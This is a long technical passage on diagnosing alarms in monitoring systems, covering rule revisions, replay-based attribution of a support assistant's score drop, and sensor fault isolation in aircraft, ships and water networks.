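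A running monitor may be partway through checking a requirement when that requirement is replaced. Carwehl and colleagues studied this problem in a network of body sensors that run on small microcontrollers. They define five adaptation patterns: change a deadline, replace an event, add a response to a chain, remove a response, or split the chain into separate requirements. Their program puts the change in the same queue as the events, so the monitor processes all earlier events under the old requirement and then continues from its current state under the new one. For example, if the thermometer has already replied and the pulse sensor has not, the monitor still waits only for the pulse sensor.

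A change took 1.01 milliseconds on average, while deleting the monitor and installing a new one took 5.11. For a support assistant, continuity is more useful than the four milliseconds saved, which hardly matter. A new monitor starts with no memory and leaves the current cycle unchecked. Carwehl and colleagues tried the patterns on one requirement with five changes and had no independent way to check the verdicts after a change. They leave a person to decide when and how a requirement should change, because they consider full automation difficult and possibly undesirable.

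When a rule changes, Lanotte's method keeps each pending obligation under the version in force when it began. If a message arrives at 10:02:05 under the 30-second rule and the team shortens the limit to 10 seconds at 10:02:20, the assistant still has until 10:02:35 to reply. The method of Carwehl and colleagues updates the running timer, so the missing reply becomes a violation at once. Lanotte's method is fairer for recording whether the assistant followed the rules in force, but if the old limit was dangerous, the team may want the new one to apply immediately.

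### When a program proposes the revision

A monitor that updates its own limits can miss a slow decline, as with the weekly reference in the previous section. For example, it might compare each day's mean with the average of the previous seven days. If the true mean falls by 0.002 a day, it is only 0.008 below that average, less than one standard error. After a month the score has dropped from 0.82 to 0.76, probably without an alarm.

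Automatic revision can also build a fault into the baseline. When the mobile app's logger loses records, the mean settles at 0.78, just as it does after the price rise. A program that accepts any level lasting two weeks would adopt 0.78 as the baseline, and the alarm that might have led someone to check the logger would stop. Lanotte notes that a monitor alone cannot distinguish a change in operating conditions from a real loss of safety.

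Lanotte's design lets an AI system propose revisions to a rule but not put them into effect. A separate program, the governor, first checks that a proposal leaves the protected parts of the rule unchanged and stays within ranges the designer set. It then tests the proposal only on new events, because the proposal may fit the old ones by chance. The revision takes effect if a lower confidence bound on its success rate passes the required level, both overall and for the protected events alone. The error allowance halves with each revision, so the total chance of a mistaken acceptance stays within a fixed limit.

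The separate test for protected events is the main contribution. Under the 30-second rule, for example, the protected events could be messages that report fraud, which make up 1% of the total. If every fraud report goes unanswered and every other message gets a prompt reply, the overall success rate is still 99%. In Lanotte's simulations of such cases, with protected shares of 1%, 3% and 5%, a test of the overall rate alone accepted the revision in all 600 runs. Adding the test for protected events prevented acceptance in every run. Another simulation covered repeated revisions over 100 histories. With the overall test alone, a revision took effect while the success rate for protected events was below the required level in 27 histories. With both tests, this didn't happen in any history.

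A third example used 30,000 simulated hospital alarms to test a proposal to extend the allowed response time from three units to eight. Overall, 95.3% of alarms met the new limit, but only 60.8% of the critical ones did. The overall test accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, while the joint test never accepted it.

The extra protection makes accepting a revision slower. To show a success rate of at least 90% for the protected group, Lanotte's bound requires 928 protected events, even if every one succeeds. If these events make up 1% of messages, collecting them takes about 92,800 messages, or about a week for a company that receives 14,000 a day. A good revision can also wait indefinitely. When the protected group's true success rate was 92%, the joint test did not accept the revision in any of 100 runs before they ended.

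All the data in these experiments is artificial, and the certificate covers only the events in the test. Applying it to later events means assuming that conditions stay the same. The certificate also depends on accurate telemetry. If the clock that stamps incoming messages runs 25 seconds slow, every reply appears to take 25 seconds longer than it did, and the 30-second rule fails day after day. A proposal to allow 60 seconds could then pass both tests, since the fault affects fraud reports and ordinary messages alike. The company would have relaxed its deadline because of a wrong clock, so it needs to know what caused an alarm before it accepts any revision.

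## Finding out what caused an alarm

When the support assistant's mean score falls from 0.82 to 0.78, the model may have gotten worse, the judge may be scoring incorrectly, or customers may be asking harder questions. The team would roll back the model in the first case, correct the judge in the second, and leave both alone in the third, but it can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

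### Why one series cannot identify its cause

The reported score is S(P, f, m), the average of m(x, f(x)) over the input stream P, where f is the assistant and m the measuring chain. Suppose m stays the same and a real change in P or f takes the mean from S₀ = 0.82 to S₁ = 0.78. Now imagine a second history in which P and f stay as they were, but the judge starts multiplying every score by S₁/S₀, about 0.951. Call this altered measuring chain m′. Then

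S(P, f, m′) = E[(S₁/S₀) · m(x, f(x))] = (S₁/S₀) · S₀ = S₁.

Both histories produce 0.78, and every score in the second still lies between 0 and 1. If the fall takes many days, changing the judge's factor each day can reproduce the whole series. A program that reads only the series must give the same answer for both histories, so any cause it names is wrong for at least one of them.

Keeping all 500 scores instead of their mean doesn't help distinguish a changed judge from worse replies. A changed judge could rank the replies as before but give them the same set of scores that the original judge would have given worse replies.

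No real change can break the fault-only properties described earlier, so if one of them breaks, the monitor has a fault. A fall in the score is not enough to show that a real change occurred, because a fault can produce any fall that a real change can.

To find the cause of the fall, the team needs a measurement that only some of the possible causes can affect. Let A be the mean score that today's judge gives to a fixed set of old replies. A depends on m but not on P or f, so if A changes by more than chance allows, m has changed. This assumes the system is built so that neither new customers nor a new model can affect the fixed set, and the team can't confirm this from the scores.

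*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm a wrong guess about the cause can do. The model in the study predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If subscribers really listen less, more of them leave. If a database join fails and the pipeline fills their listening counts with zeros, recorded activity falls in the same way, but nobody has become more likely to leave.

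They compared two ways to estimate the model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without new labels. The first gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new inputs, and assumes the subscribers changed. The second keeps the old labels but shifts the recorded values, and assumes the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 simulated draws from a real dataset.

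| What really changed | Assuming the subscribers changed | Assuming the recording changed | Assuming nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Assuming the wrong cause gave a worse estimate than ignoring the alarm. When both causes were present, assuming only one was also worse than ignoring the alarm.

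### Evidence that separates the causes

| Evidence | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference items | Inputs and model, as reasons for a change in these items' scores | The items may lack the kind of reply that the judge now scores differently |
| A second instrument | A fault in one instrument alone, if both show the same fall | The two may share a faulty part |
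| Intermediate stages | Every stage before a point where the records are still normal | The records at that point may omit what changed |
| Duration and shape | Causes with the wrong timing, such as a holiday that ended before the fall | A judge update and a new return policy both produce a sudden step |
| Number of affected signals | A fault in one sensor, if signals that don't depend on it moved too | A shared logger can move every signal at once |
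| Version logs | Declared changes made after the fall began | Suppliers make undeclared changes, and a harmless release can fall on the same day |

The shape of the change over time is the weakest evidence here. For example, if a supplier moved its customers to a new judge in stages, the results would show the same pattern as gradual drift even if the system hadn't drifted.

The team learns more from counting affected signals if it first works out which signals each cause should move. A change in the mix of questions doesn't change the mean score for delivery questions or for billing disputes, whereas a stricter judge will probably lower both. A worse model might lower both too, so this comparison can distinguish a change in the inputs from the other two causes, but not a worse model from a stricter judge. Hinder and colleagues describe a related limit on methods that search for the records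 affected by drift. A degrading sensor changes every record collected after the fault begins, so a list of affected records does little to explain the drift.

Version logs help only if someone connects an entry to the symptom. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), complaints about Anthropic's Claude models rose sharply on 29 August 2025, the day the company changed how it spread requests across its servers. The change sent more short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It was a routine change, and engineers didn't immediately suspect it.

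### Splitting the fall by replay

Replay means sending stored records through today's components and changing one component at a time. The support team has 500 conversations from before the fall, and the old judge's scores for them average 0.820.

| Inputs | Answers from | Scores from | Mean | Fall at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Old model | Old judge | 0.820 | |
| Stored | Old model | Today's judge | 0.790 | 0.030 |
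| Stored | Today's model | Today's judge | 0.788 | 0.002 |
| Live | Today's model | Today's judge | 0.780 | 0.008 |

Each row differs from the one above in only one component, so the total fall of 0.040 splits into 0.030 from the judge, 0.002 from the model and 0.008 from the inputs.

These shares have sampling errors. The judge's and the model's shares come from paired comparisons of the same 500 conversations, so differences between easy and hard conversations cancel. If the change in a conversation's score from one row to the next has a standard deviation of 0.10, each of these two shares has a standard error of 0.10/√500, or about 0.0045. The judge's share is nearly seven standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.039. The model's share is less than half a standard error from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.011.

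The input share compares 500 old conversations with 500 different ones, so the variation between conversations doesn't cancel out. With the usual standard deviation of 0.20, its standard error is √(0.20²/500 + 0.20²/500), or about 0.013, which is larger than the share. Only the judge's share is distinguishable from zero.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true input effect of 0.008, the team would need to score about 9,800 conversations from each period, which is nearly a full day's traffic. If the log records the topic of every conversation, the team can compare the share of disputes in each period instead, without scoring more conversations. Delivery questions average 0.86 and disputes 0.66, so a rise in disputes from 20% to 24% of conversations would lower the mean by 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008. With 10,000 conversations from each period, the change in the share of disputes has a standard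 error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of four points would be obvious. This test would miss a change within a topic, such as disputes becoming harder to resolve.

The stored answers have not changed, so the judge's share reflects a difference in scoring between the two judges, not a loss of quality. The rescoring doesn't show which judge's scores are right. If the old judge scored too high, 0.790 may be the better figure.

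### Why the order of replacement matters

The team replaced the judge first and the model second. Suppose the supplier still offers the old judge, and today's model gets a mean score of 0.808 from it on the stored inputs. Replacing the model first lowers the mean from 0.820 to 0.808, and replacing the judge then lowers it to 0.788. In this order, the model accounts for 0.012 of the fall instead of 0.002, and the judge accounts for 0.020 instead of 0.030. The combined fall is 0.032 in both orders.

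The two orders give different results because the changes interact. For instance, today's model might write shorter replies, which the old judge marked down but today's judge barely penalizes. The effect of switching to today's model then depends on which judge scores the replies.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a component's share over every possible order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among several distributions that shifted together. In this example, the judge's share is 0.025 and the model's is 0.007. Three components have six possible orders and eight combinations of old and new versions. The replay table covers four of the combinations, and the other four each require rerunning the old model or the old judge. If the supplier has withdrawn them, the team can't compute the average.

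The average is also only a convention for dividing up an interaction. To choose a repair, a team needs to know how much performance would improve if it restored one component and left everything else as it is. Leest and colleagues call this the repair gain. They illustrated it with twelve weeks of the subscriber model, adding five faults to the data. In week 6, a failed join affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units was by far the most valuable repair, yet an estimate based on the old mix of subscribers gave it a slightly negative value. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a fault was a poor guide to what to repair first, at least in this one constructed case.

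### What replay leaves out

The table assigns the last 0.008 to the inputs, but that figure is just what remains after the other causes are accounted for. It could also include faults in the live logger, the sampling program or the production servers, because live conversations pass through all three and the stored ones bypass them. For example, if the mobile app's logger were losing routine conversations, the replay would show the loss as a change in the inputs.

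When rerunning the model on a stored conversation, the team should generate one reply at a time, each with the stored conversation before it as context, because the customer's later messages respond to the old model's replies. The order-lookup tool should return its stored results, because today's database would give a different answer about last month's parcel. It is better to run each message several times, since the same message can produce different replies.

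Even a careful replay can miss a fault that depends on production conditions. Anthropic found three such bugs in 2025. One sent requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another was in the compiler that prepares the model for its chips. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An engineer who replayed stored prompts on a quiet test server could easily have concluded that the model was fine. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem.

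The model's share of 0.002 should therefore be read as no change in the model under the replay's conditions. Sending the stored messages through the production route at busy and quiet hours would strengthen the test.

### Several causes at once

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes that affected Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in March and April 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality.

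At first, Anthropic didn't reproduce the problems in its own use or tests. An unrelated change to the display had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. The company found the effect of the new instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. This is a company's account of causes it did find, so we can't use it to estimate how often such mixtures remain unexplained.

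Splitting the data before looking for a cause may help. A mean over all sessions mixes affected and unaffected users. Comparing fresh sessions with resumed ones would have pointed towards the idle-session bug. For the support assistant, the useful splits are probably by topic, app, model version and server.

After finding one cause, the team should correct for it and test what remains. The stored answers average 0.790 under today's judge, so that becomes the new baseline. With the sampling error used earlier, the alarm limit moves from 0.795 to about 0.765. The live mean of 0.780 is above the new limit, but a real fall of 0.010 is still possible.

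Two causes can also cancel each other out. If the judge becomes more lenient by 0.03 while the replies get worse by 0.03, the mean stays at 0.82 and no alarm sounds. The team should therefore re-score its reference items on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. Automatic attribution can also miss one of two causes. When both the judge's alarm and the product's alarm fire, the method in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) attributes the change to the judge, unless the judge's alarm fires much later.

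Identifying only some of the faults still helps. Leest and colleagues combined a change in the population with four simultaneous data faults and varied how many of the faults they specified to their method. The average error of its estimates fell with each additional fault specified. With at least one of the four specified, the method estimated current performance better than reweighting alone on every dataset and measure. But all the faults were simulated, and the experiment didn't test the effect of misidentifying a fault, which is a real danger in practice.

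### Faults that two instruments share

Suppose the team adds a second judge, and both judges show the same fall. This rules out a fault in one judge alone, but not a fault in something they both depend on.

If the logger starts cutting off replies after 2,000 characters, both judges will mark the long replies down as incomplete. Human reviewers who read the same log will agree with the judges. To detect the fault, someone has to compare the log with a copy that didn't pass through the logger, such as the text on the customer's screen. Two judges built on the same language model have a similar weakness, because the supplier can change both on the same day by updating the model.

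Sharing a component can make two judges much more likely to be wrong at the same time. If each judge has a fault in 2% of months and the faults are independent, both are faulty in 0.04% of months, or about once in two hundred years. If they share a logger that fails in 1% of months, both are wrong in at least 1% of months, which is 25 times as often. Adding a third judge that reads the same log would hardly lower that rate. Before relying on agreement, the team should list what the instruments share: the logger, the clock, the underlying model, the copy of the return policy and the query. Engineers of physical systems have long dealt with the same problem in redundant sensors, as the next section describes.

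### The context that an investigation needs

Much of the evidence in an investigation comes from outside the monitored records. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 peer-reviewed studies that use such evidence. It defines this evidence, which it calls "context", as any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and correct answers.

In one hypothetical example, page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data behind an online shop's model. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the team can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the team needs to retrain the model. Or someone may have changed the format of a table, in which case the team needs to make a repair. The alert looks the same in each case, so an engineer has to check the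 campaign calendar, market news, error logs and the age of the data to find the cause.

The review classifies each piece of context by which part of the world or the system it describes, what kind of information it gives, and what form it was recorded in. Twenty combinations of these recur. The table lists five that are relevant to finding a cause, with support examples added.

| Context | Studies | Example for the support assistant |
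|---|---|---|
| Lineage, the path from source data to a reported value | 3 | The judge calls, table and query behind the daily mean |
| Notices of changes upstream | 4 | A colleague's message about rewritten help pages |
| Condition of the data pipeline | 5 | The age of the assistant's copy of those pages |
| External conditions | 10 | Holidays, price rises and delivery strikes |
| Scenarios that experts expect | 6 | A competitor closes and its customers arrive |

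The counts show only what researchers have written about in peer-reviewed papers up to 2024. The review doesn't test whether context makes a diagnosis faster or more accurate. Lineage appears in only three studies, even though it lets an engineer trace a wrong value back to the step that produced it. Leest and colleagues also report that contextual knowledge is often scattered across chat threads, old documents and engineers' memories.

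The paper illustrates this with an invented investigation. A shop sends retention offers to customers who seem likely to leave, and the number of offers rises by 22% in a week. The model is up to date, but recorded customer activity has fallen. There was no public holiday to explain the fall. A competitor's campaign aimed at young adults is also unlikely, because the age mix is unchanged and activity fell in every customer group. The team traces the activity data back to a table of sessions and learns from a forwarded chat message that new software records session length in a new field. The old field is now empty in about 35% of events, and the pipeline drops those sessions. When the team reruns the calculation on data from before the software change, activity and offers return to normal.

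The team in this example looked at external explanations before it inspected the pipeline. It would have found the fault with much less work if it had started by counting empty fields.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search over a diagram of causes and effects. The engineer finds which subsystem the shift came from, then which component within it, and looks for outside causes only if no internal cause explains the shift. At each stage, an algorithm replaces the current relationship between a variable and its direct causes with the earlier one. If customer activity fell because the customers are now younger, the shift comes from the mix of ages, and the relationship between age and activity is unchanged. If activity fell at every age, that relationship has changed.

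*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, presents such maps as a way to distinguish internal faults from external changes. The 2025 proposal outlines the method and a research agenda but reports no test, so it provides no evidence that the maps can do this. The method also requires a correct map. When several causes act together, the scores may be spread over many variables, and the proposal suggests investigating the candidates in parallel.

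### An order of work

The support team can arrange its checks so that cheap ones come first and each later check can rely on the earlier ones.

1. **Trace completeness.** Compare record counts, heartbeats, gaps in record numbers and failed judge calls with their usual levels. This takes minutes, and every later step depends on the trace.
2. **Versions.** List all changes to the model, prompt, judge, help pages, tools and queries around the time the fall began, and ask suppliers about changes they didn't announce.
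3. **Reference items.** Send the fixed items to today's judge. If their scores move by more than chance allows, the judge or the way the team calls it has changed.
4. **Replay.** Split the fall among judge, model and remainder, with a standard error for each.
5. **Labels.** Have people who know the current policy assess a sample of old and new replies against the right answers.

Labels come last because they are slow and expensive. With 200 replies from each period and a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.02, so a real fall of 0.04 would be only two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish from noise. But only labels measure Q, the real quality of the replies, and they can reveal concept drift that the judge misses. If wrong answers could cost customers money, the team should order the labels on the first day and do the other checks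 while it waits.

An alarm can have more than one cause, so a team that finds one still needs to complete the other steps. If the log has lost records and the judge has also changed, a team that stops after repairing the logger will blame the model for the remaining fall.

### What to suspend in the meantime

Above all, the team should stop any retraining on data from the suspect period. In the streaming example, the failed join records active subscribers as having listened to nothing, and most of them stay. A model retrained on those records would learn that inactivity is a weak sign of leaving, and repairing the join later wouldn't undo the training. Likewise, if the support team trains its assistant on the replies the judge scores highest, a change in the judge will alter how the assistant replies. Retraining also adds another model to the comparison, which makes the original fall harder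 to explain.

The company should also stop revising alarm limits automatically, because a revision could turn the fault into the new normal level. It should hold off on optional releases of the model, prompt or judge, and on any decision based on the suspect score, such as a choice between two prompts. It should pause the scheduled deletion of old records, since it may need them for a replay.

Checks that don't depend on the suspect component should continue. For example, a stricter judge doesn't affect the rule against refunds without an identity check. If the fall might be real and the possible harm is serious, the company can send the riskiest conversations to human colleagues until it knows more. This step is easy to reverse.

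### When to record "undetermined"

A team should end the investigation without naming a cause if the remaining explanations predict the same results for every measurement it can still make, or if their predictions differ by less than the sampling error. The 2025 proposal by Leest and colleagues includes the outcome "Cannot Determine" for shifts that no known internal fault or known external factor explains. Their later study of the subscriber model contains such a case. In week 8 the model's performance deteriorated sharply, and would have done so even without the added faults. The observed share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, but the researchers did not establish why.

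A separate verdict for each component is better than one for the whole alarm. In the running example, the change in the judge accounts for 0.021 to 0.039 of the fall. The replay detected no change in the model, although the model could still account for a fall of up to 0.011. The effect of the inputs is undetermined, so the entry should also record what would settle the question, here a comparison of topic shares across all conversations, and when someone will look again.

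The team can act before it knows the cause. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but it reverted the code for that model as a precaution. If this had turned out to be unnecessary, Anthropic could have restored the newer code.

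## Sensor faults and real change in physical systems

Engineers who run aircraft, ships and factories often have to decide whether a changed reading comes from the machine or the instrument. They call this fault detection and isolation. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and isolation means finding which component caused it.

The basic tool is the residual, a sensor's reading minus the value predicted from other signals. The prediction can come from a second sensor of the same kind, or from a model that calculates, say, a motor's temperature from its speed and load. If the prediction is good, the residual stays near zero as the motor heats up and cools down. It moves away from zero when a sensor fails or when the relationship between the signals changes.

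### Three thermometers

Suppose sensors A, B and C measure the temperature of the oil in one tank. Each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28 °C. The monitor flags any difference larger than three times that, or about 0.85 °C.

| Situation | A | B | C | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
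| Normal | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| C reads 2° too high | 71.3 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 0.1 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| The oil warms by 2° | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| All three read 2° too high | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| A and B read 2° too high | 73.3 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When only sensor C is wrong, A − C and B − C are large but A − B is normal, so the engineer can tell that C is the faulty one. With only A and C, the engineer would know that one of them was wrong but not which.

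The choice of residual also affects which sensors the monitor flags. If the monitor compared each sensor with the average of the other two, C's error would enter all three residuals. They would be −1.0 for A, −1.15 for B and 2.15 for C. All three exceed that comparison's three-sigma limit of 0.73 in magnitude, so the monitor would flag A and B, which are healthy, along with C.

The method fails when sensors share a fault. If all three sensors depend on one power supply and it raises every reading by 2°, the table shows the same numbers as when the oil really warms. If only A and B share the faulty part, a majority vote identifies C as faulty, although it is the only sensor that works. The method also assumes all three sensors measure the same thing. A heater close to C could warm the oil only there, and C would look faulty even though its reading was correct.

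Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues recommend comparing several "potentially dissimilar" sensors when an aircraft estimates its position. They also suggest comparing a command with its effect. For example, after a command to climb, the altitude must rise within three seconds. If the altimeter shows no rise, either the aircraft failed to climb or the altimeter failed to register the climb, and another signal is needed to tell which.

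### A degraded camera or a new runway

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of whether monitors can tell a bad sensor from a changed environment. The test used a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images, and a controller steers by these estimates.

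One monitor tracks the images and another tracks the position errors. A degraded camera should change the images but not the distribution of position errors. At a new airport with a wider runway, the aircraft also strays further from the centreline, so the position errors should change. An image alarm therefore suggests a camera fault, and a position alarm suggests a change in the environment.

Each monitor is an anytime-valid betting test, as described earlier. A small neural network receives two samples and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can't do better than chance. The monitor's value starts at 1, and each correct prediction multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The monitor raises an alarm at 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% per monitor. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct predictions.

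Over 100 trials, the image monitor took an average of 14.92 iterations to detect the degraded camera, and the position monitor took an average of 21.73 to detect the new airport. An older martingale method took 38.10 and 62.80. Neither method raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. The image monitor needed at least 13 iterations to detect a change, so its average of 14.92 means that the network was nearly always right and that this camera fault was easy to spot.

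Hindy and colleagues then measured the effect of a wrong diagnosis. The right repair is to replace the camera if it has degraded, or to retrain the network with extra weight on recent images if the airport is new. The wrong repair is the one meant for the other cause. The table gives the mean squared error of the position estimates, which was 0.17 before either change.

| What changed | No repair | Retraining with equal weights | Wrong repair | Right repair |
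|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera degraded | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing a healthy camera at a new airport had almost no effect. Retraining on images from a faulty camera halved the error, but this may be the more dangerous mistake, because the partial recovery gives the engineer less reason to inspect a camera that is still deteriorating.

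The same figures are weaker evidence of how accurate a diagnosis has to be. If both causes were equally common, choosing between the two targeted repairs by coin toss would give an average error of about 0.40, compared with 0.49 for retraining with equal weights. Most of the advantage of targeted repair comes from how well the right repair works.

In simulated deployments of 1,000 iterations, repairs targeted using the monitors prevented every crash. Applying all repairs at fixed intervals led to an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. Servicing twice as often as changes occurred gave a lower average error than using the monitors (0.248 against 0.281), but there were still 3.8 crashes on average, because a change just after a service went unrepaired until the next one. These counts depend on how severe the researchers made the changes, since an unrepaired change took the aircraft off the runway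 within 45 iterations.

### When both monitors fire

The diagnosis depends on the assumption that a degraded camera leaves the position errors unchanged. The fourth experiment, which added a monitor for image brightness, contradicts that assumption. These are the average numbers of iterations before each alarm.

| What changed | Image monitor | Position monitor | Brightness monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
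| Camera degraded | 15.51 | 26.15 | no alarm |
| New environment | 22.72 | 16.41 | no alarm |
| Images darkened | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 |

The image and position monitors both fired in every row. This makes sense because the aircraft steers by what the camera shows, so noise in the images causes steering errors, which change its path along the runway. Since both monitors fired, the diagnosis depended on which fired first. This rule was correct in every trial with a degraded camera or a new environment, and in 89% of trials with darkened images.

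The correct monitor raised its alarm only five to eleven iterations before the other, on average. A milder camera fault or a less sensitive image monitor could reverse the order. An engineer who arrives after both alarms also needs to know exactly when each one started, because the list of active alarms would be the same for either cause.

Hindy and colleagues simulated the camera fault by adding noise that grew at each step, until the images were so bad that the aircraft ran off the runway. Slow calibration loss could look different. Suppose the camera's mounting turns by a fraction of a degree each month. The images stay sharp, but the estimated distance from the centreline is now wrong by a constant amount. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, so the aircraft taxis to one side of the line while its estimates look normal. A monitor that reads those estimates could miss the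 fault, but a satellite position fix could reveal it.

The hardware trial used a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and docks with a target, as a spacecraft would. The monitors detected a degraded camera in 23.45 iterations, compared with 31.9 for the older method, and a new environment in 18.20, compared with 58.3. They again raised no false alarms. The robot and its images were real, but the camera degradation was still simulated by adding noise, and the "new environment" was a starting point about a metre from the old one.

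Monitors can also use the intermediate results that perception software computes between the camera image and the final estimate. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) proposes reliability tests on these results, which are more compact than raw images and more informative than the final output. The tests could help locate a fault inside the software, but if they all depend on one camera, a fault in that camera could affect all of them.

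### Size, sign and duration in ship motors

A monitor may be able to separate faults from harmless changes in a single residual if the two have different shapes over time. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, tried this with a total of 162 years of measurements from 45 electric propulsion motors on 15 ships. A model uses each motor's power, speed, torque and cooling to predict the temperature at six points in its windings, and the monitor tracks the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and predicted temperatures.

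A real shift prompted the study. On several ships, the residuals moved abruptly and stayed at the new level, in one case going from being centred on zero to about −7 degrees. The cause was maintenance work that had changed how the motors were cooled. After a downward shift like this, an overheating motor's residual has to rise about seven degrees just to reach zero, so the alarm comes late or not at all. An upward shift causes false alarms.

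The rule separates faults from drift by the size, sign and duration of the change in the residual. A fault is a large rise over a few hours. Drift is a smaller change, up or down, that lasts for more than a day. The monitor estimates any lasting offset and subtracts it from the residual. It bases the estimate on older data so that a developing fault doesn't become part of the correction.

To test the rule, Tveten and Stakkeland inserted 1,000 simulated overheating events into the real data for each scenario. All the real drifts were downward, so the researchers reversed these to create an upward scenario. The corrected results below use a moving average to estimate the offset.

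| Drift | Monitor | False alarms | Faults detected | Median minutes left before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward (real) | No correction | 4 | 93.1% | 48 |
| Downward (real) | With correction | 4 | 97.0% | 56 |
| Downward (real) | Fixed limit of 130 °C | 0 | 100% | 15 |
| Upward (reversed) | No correction | 189 | 93.6% | 49 |
| Upward (reversed) | With correction | 4 | 89.5% | 42 |
| Upward (reversed) | Fixed limit of 130 °C | 1 | 100% | 15 |

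Correction removed nearly all the false alarms after an upward drift but missed more faults. The fixed temperature limit missed none, but it typically gave the crew only a quarter of an hour's warning. Tveten and Stakkeland suggest running the two together, and note that setting the fixed limit as low as 130 °C required detailed knowledge of how the ships had operated.

The study distinguishes a dangerous change in the motor (an overheating winding) from a harmless one (a change in the cooling). Both are real changes, and the study assumes that the sensors work. Sensor faults could cause errors. For example, only one of the six sensors registers the heat in the simulated overheating, because a hotspot can be small, and a broken sensor whose reading climbed at the same rate would produce identical data. A vote among the six sensors wouldn't resolve this, because it would dismiss a real hotspot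 as a sensor fault.

Correcting the residual for calibration loss can keep the residual monitor working but leave the sensor fault in place for everything else that reads the sensor. If a sensor comes to read 7° too low, the correction removes the offset from the residual, and the early warning works as before. But the fixed limit now trips when the true temperature is 137 °C. At the simulated rate of 0.62° a minute, that is about 11 minutes later, which takes up most of the 15 minutes the crew would have had.

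The rule is also weak against slow motor faults. If the cooling system clogs over several weeks, the temperature rises a little and stays up. This fits the rule's definition of drift, so the correction can mask the fault. Tveten and Stakkeland call this the worst case. The delay in the correction protects only against faults shorter than the delay.

The same danger arises in steel rolling, where a new product and a failing bearing can both change the distribution of the sensor readings. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that adapts to every change will also adapt to the failure. The paper's method detects a change, updates the model, and shows an operator how much each signal contributes to the model's predictions. In its example, the median contribution of one electric-current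 signal fell below zero as a bearing began to fail. The operator considers this along with the raw signals and recent repairs, then decides whether the change is a failure. The data came from a simulator built from real measurements. Because a person makes the final decision, the method doesn't show that a program can tell a failure from a product change.

### Which sensor changed in a water network

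A water company with pressure sensors at many points can examine where a change occurred as well as its shape. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) locate faulty sensors by training a model to predict, from the pressures in a record, when it was collected. Once a sensor fails, the model can use its readings to tell whether a record comes from before or after the failure. To find the faulty sensor, they shuffle one sensor's readings at a time and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the date, which engineers call feature importance.

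Hinder and colleagues tried the method on simulated pressures from L-Town, a model water network, with realistic demand and two sensor faults at different times. The method identified both faulty sensors, though with some delay. They report similar results with other sensors and faults, but they plot the outcome without giving an error rate or the length of the delay.

A follow-up paper, *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2023), explains why the method can work. It models a leak as extra demand that changes the behaviour of the whole network. A sensor fault changes only that sensor's measurement. If the date can be predicted from one sensor's readings but not from its neighbours' readings, it is reasonable to suspect a fault in that sensor.

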